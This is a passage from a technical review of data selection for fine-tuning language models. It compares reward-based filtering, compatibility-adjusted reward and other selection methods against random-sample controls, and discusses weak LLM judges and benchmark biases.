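| Compatibility-adjusted reward | 0.89 |

The best reward model predicted performance well, but ArmoRM predicted it no better than answer length did. This is surprising because ArmoRM made the best selection in the pooled test on HelpSteer. A reward model that picks good answers from a mixed pool may be less suited to comparing the styles of different chat models.

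Average reward also did not capture what Xu and colleagues call the Larger Models' Paradox. Larger models in a family usually wrote answers with higher rewards, but small base models sometimes learned more from a medium-sized model's answers. For instance, answers from Llama 3.1 70B worked better than those from the 405B version. Xu and colleagues suggest that the largest models' answers can be too different from what a small model already writes.

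Their compatibility-adjusted reward takes this into account:

CAR = r / (1 + β × L)

Here r is the dataset's mean reward, L is the base model's average loss on the dataset's answers before fine-tuning, and β is a constant set to 3. Two datasets with the same mean reward thus get different values if the answers in one are harder for the base model to predict.

The improvement over the best plain reward is small and comes mostly from one base model, Qwen2.5 3B, where the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.81. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation fell slightly.

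The formula also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose one dataset has a mean reward of 2 and a loss of 0.5, and another has a mean reward of 4 and a loss of 1. Their adjusted rewards are 0.8 and 1.0. If the reward model added 10 to every score, the adjusted rewards would be 4.8 and 3.5, which reverses the order, although the Bradley-Terry loss would be the same. With negative rewards, a higher loss raises the adjusted reward. A developer who uses the formula should check that a reasonable shift in the scores doesn't change the order of the datasets.

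Because all the datasets in the study had the same prompts, any prompt offset raised or lowered all their averages equally. The correlations show that average reward can help choose which model should write the answers, but they provide little evidence about whether to keep or discard individual pairs with different prompts.

### When random selection does as well

Random samples are hard to beat when the dataset is very large. Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods that don't need a stronger model to score the data, including IFD. They used each method to choose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a mixture of over a million examples from 16 sources, and from 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. The table shows averages over tests of reasoning, maths, code, knowledge and instruction following.

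| Dataset and base model | Full data | Five random samples | Six selection methods | Selected by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 59.7 | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 58.2 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 57.2 | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 61.7 | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 58.6 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 54.6 | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 55.5 |

A method no better or worse than random selection would beat all five random samples one time in six, or in about 4 of the 24 cases here, and would lose to all five equally often. The six methods beat all five samples in 5 cases and lost to all five in 10, so several of the methods were probably worse than random selection.

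Xia and colleagues also report significance tests in which no method was reliably better than random selection. These tests add little, because they appear to pool scores from different benchmarks. Scores ranged from about 30 on one benchmark to over 80 on another, and that spread would hide a difference of one or two points. The comparison with five separate random samples is more informative.

None of the six methods used a reward model, so the study doesn't test reward filtering directly, but it does show why a random control is necessary. It also supports a control based on length, because choosing examples by length after grouping them by topic beat every random sample for Llama 3, though it made no clear difference for Qwen2.

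Models trained on the full data beat those trained on random samples in all four rows, and more clearly on instruction following than on the average score. On the strict version of IFEval, they scored 1.9 to 4.1 points above the best of the five random-sample models. Training on the full data took far more steps, so the gain may come from longer training as well as from more data. Developers who care about instruction following still have reason to be cautious about large cuts to the data.

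Training on a random sample can also beat training on the full data. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, which ranged from 52,000 to 100,000 examples in size. Their method has the model answer each prompt five times and favours prompts whose answers differ in several ways. They trained every model with five seeds and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

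| Dataset | Model | Full data | Random 10,000 | Selected 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3 8B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 50.9 |
| WizardLM | Llama 3 8B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
| CoT | Llama 3 8B | 40.2 | 38.7 | 45.1 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| WizardLM | Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| CoT | Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.7 |

For Qwen2.5, the random sample did better than the full data every time. On Alpaca-GPT4, 2.7 of the selected data's 5.0-point gain over the full data came from training on less data. For Llama 3, training on less data lowered the score by about a point, and selection made up for it. Both were chat models that had already been instruction-tuned, and further training on older data may have damaged the stronger one more.

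*MoDS* and similar work compare a small selection only with the full data, so their results are ambiguous, because a random selection of the same size might also beat the full data. Random selection doesn't always do so, however. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), Llama 2 models trained on random samples of 5% to 15% of Alpaca often did worse than models trained on all of it, especially with the 5% samples.

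Li, Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on examples from different parts of their ranking. The result was 50.9 with the top 10,000 examples, 42.7 with the middle 10,000 and 37.9 with the bottom 10,000. A useful ranking score should produce this pattern, and the same test would suit a reward model.

The method groups prompts into 1,000 clusters and selects from each. With 200, 500 or 2,000 clusters, the result was between 45.2 and 46.2, about the same as for a random sample. The whole gain on this dataset therefore depended on using 1,000 clusters, and the cluster counts were tested on the same benchmarks as the main comparison.

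### A selection rule that lost its advantage

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give an example of how a missing control can mislead. They wanted training examples that showed real reasoning, so they scored 62,562 examples for signs of it, such as noticing a mistake or checking a result, and kept the 15,607 that scored highest. Earlier comparisons between versions of their data had suggested that a smaller dataset was better.

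They then predicted in writing that selection would score more than 2 points higher than random sampling, and trained on 15,607 examples drawn at random from the same data. Average accuracy was 69.5% with selection, 69.0% with the random sample and 69.5% with all the examples. The earlier comparisons were misleading because the smaller datasets came from different versions of the data, and so differed in more than size.

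The results varied so much between seeds that a difference of half a point doesn't prove that selection was useless. An effect of several points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. But the random control removed the evidence that selection had helped, and it required only one more training run.

### A comparison too weak to decide

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered preference data in two ways, by the raw reward score and by the score minus a prompt baseline. Each filter kept 30% of the data. The two selections had a Jaccard index of 0.30, meaning that of the examples kept by at least one filter, 30% were kept by both. Because the selections were the same size, about 46% of each was also in the other.

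They used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,449 pairs from each selection, updating all the weights in one version and only a small set of added weights in another. The trained models won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the original model. The two filters were also almost equal when compared with each other, with a 51% win rate under both judges (95% intervals 49% to 54% and 49% to 52%).

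Training had hardly changed how the models did in these comparisons, so there was little chance of seeing an effect from the data. The judges were also unreliable. When the order of the two answers was swapped, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22% to 27% of the prompts, and the other on only 8% to 12%.

Suppose a judge is consistent on 25% of the prompts and chooses by position on the rest, which gives each model a win rate of exactly 50% on those. If one model wins 60% of the consistent prompts, its overall win rate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 50%, or 52.5%. If the judge is consistent on only 10% of the prompts, the overall win rate is 51%. Both figures are inside the reported intervals, so one filter could have been clearly better without the test detecting it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore conclude that they established neither a difference nor equivalence.

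A developer can avoid this problem by first checking that the test detects a change that should matter. For example, a model trained on data with a third of the answers swapped between prompts should do clearly worse than one trained on the original data. If the benchmark can't distinguish the two models, it won't detect the effect of a mild filter either.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the original data probably matters most, since a filter can do little for data that is already clean. The experiment with five answers per prompt had little room for improvement because one competent model wrote all the answers. By contrast, ToolRM filtered a mixture of four sources, and at least part of that mixture made the model worse on API-Bank.

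A filter's effect also depends on how much data it removes. Xia and colleagues kept about 1% of OpenHermes and 2% of WildChat, and keeping so little magnifies any bias in the score. In the earlier example with plain prose and bullet points, removing the lowest-scoring 20% reduced the share of prose from 50% to 46%, but keeping only the highest-scoring 1% would reduce it to about 20%.

On OpenHermes, IFD selected very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens, and did worse than all five random samples with both base models. When Li, Wang and colleagues used it to keep 10% to 20% of smaller datasets, it beat random selection in five of six cases. The finding that random selection is hard to beat when keeping 1% of the data is therefore weak evidence against removing the lowest 10% by reward score.

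Reduced diversity explains part of the harm from extreme selection. Xia and colleagues repeated four of the methods after grouping OpenHermes examples by topic, selecting the highest-scoring examples within every group. A method that selects answers with a high loss improved from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama 3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2. The other methods changed less, and two of the eight results got slightly worse. Random sampling roughly keeps the original mix of topics without grouping, which gives it an advantage over selecting by a score that favours a few topics.

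The benchmark also favors some kinds of answers over others. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers by GPT-4, it averaged 5.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, compared with 14.9 when fine-tuned on answers by the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. They suggest that the shorter style of GPT-4's answers lowered the judges' scores. The gap was similar on the length-controlled score alone (6.6 against 16.1), so the length correction may not remove the effect of everything that goes with length, such as the amount of detail.

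If the reward model and the LLM judge give high scores to the same traits, filtering can produce a gain that users would not notice. If the filtered model beats the model trained on the random control on chat benchmarks but not on IFEval, maths or code, the developer should have people compare the two models' answers without telling them which is which.
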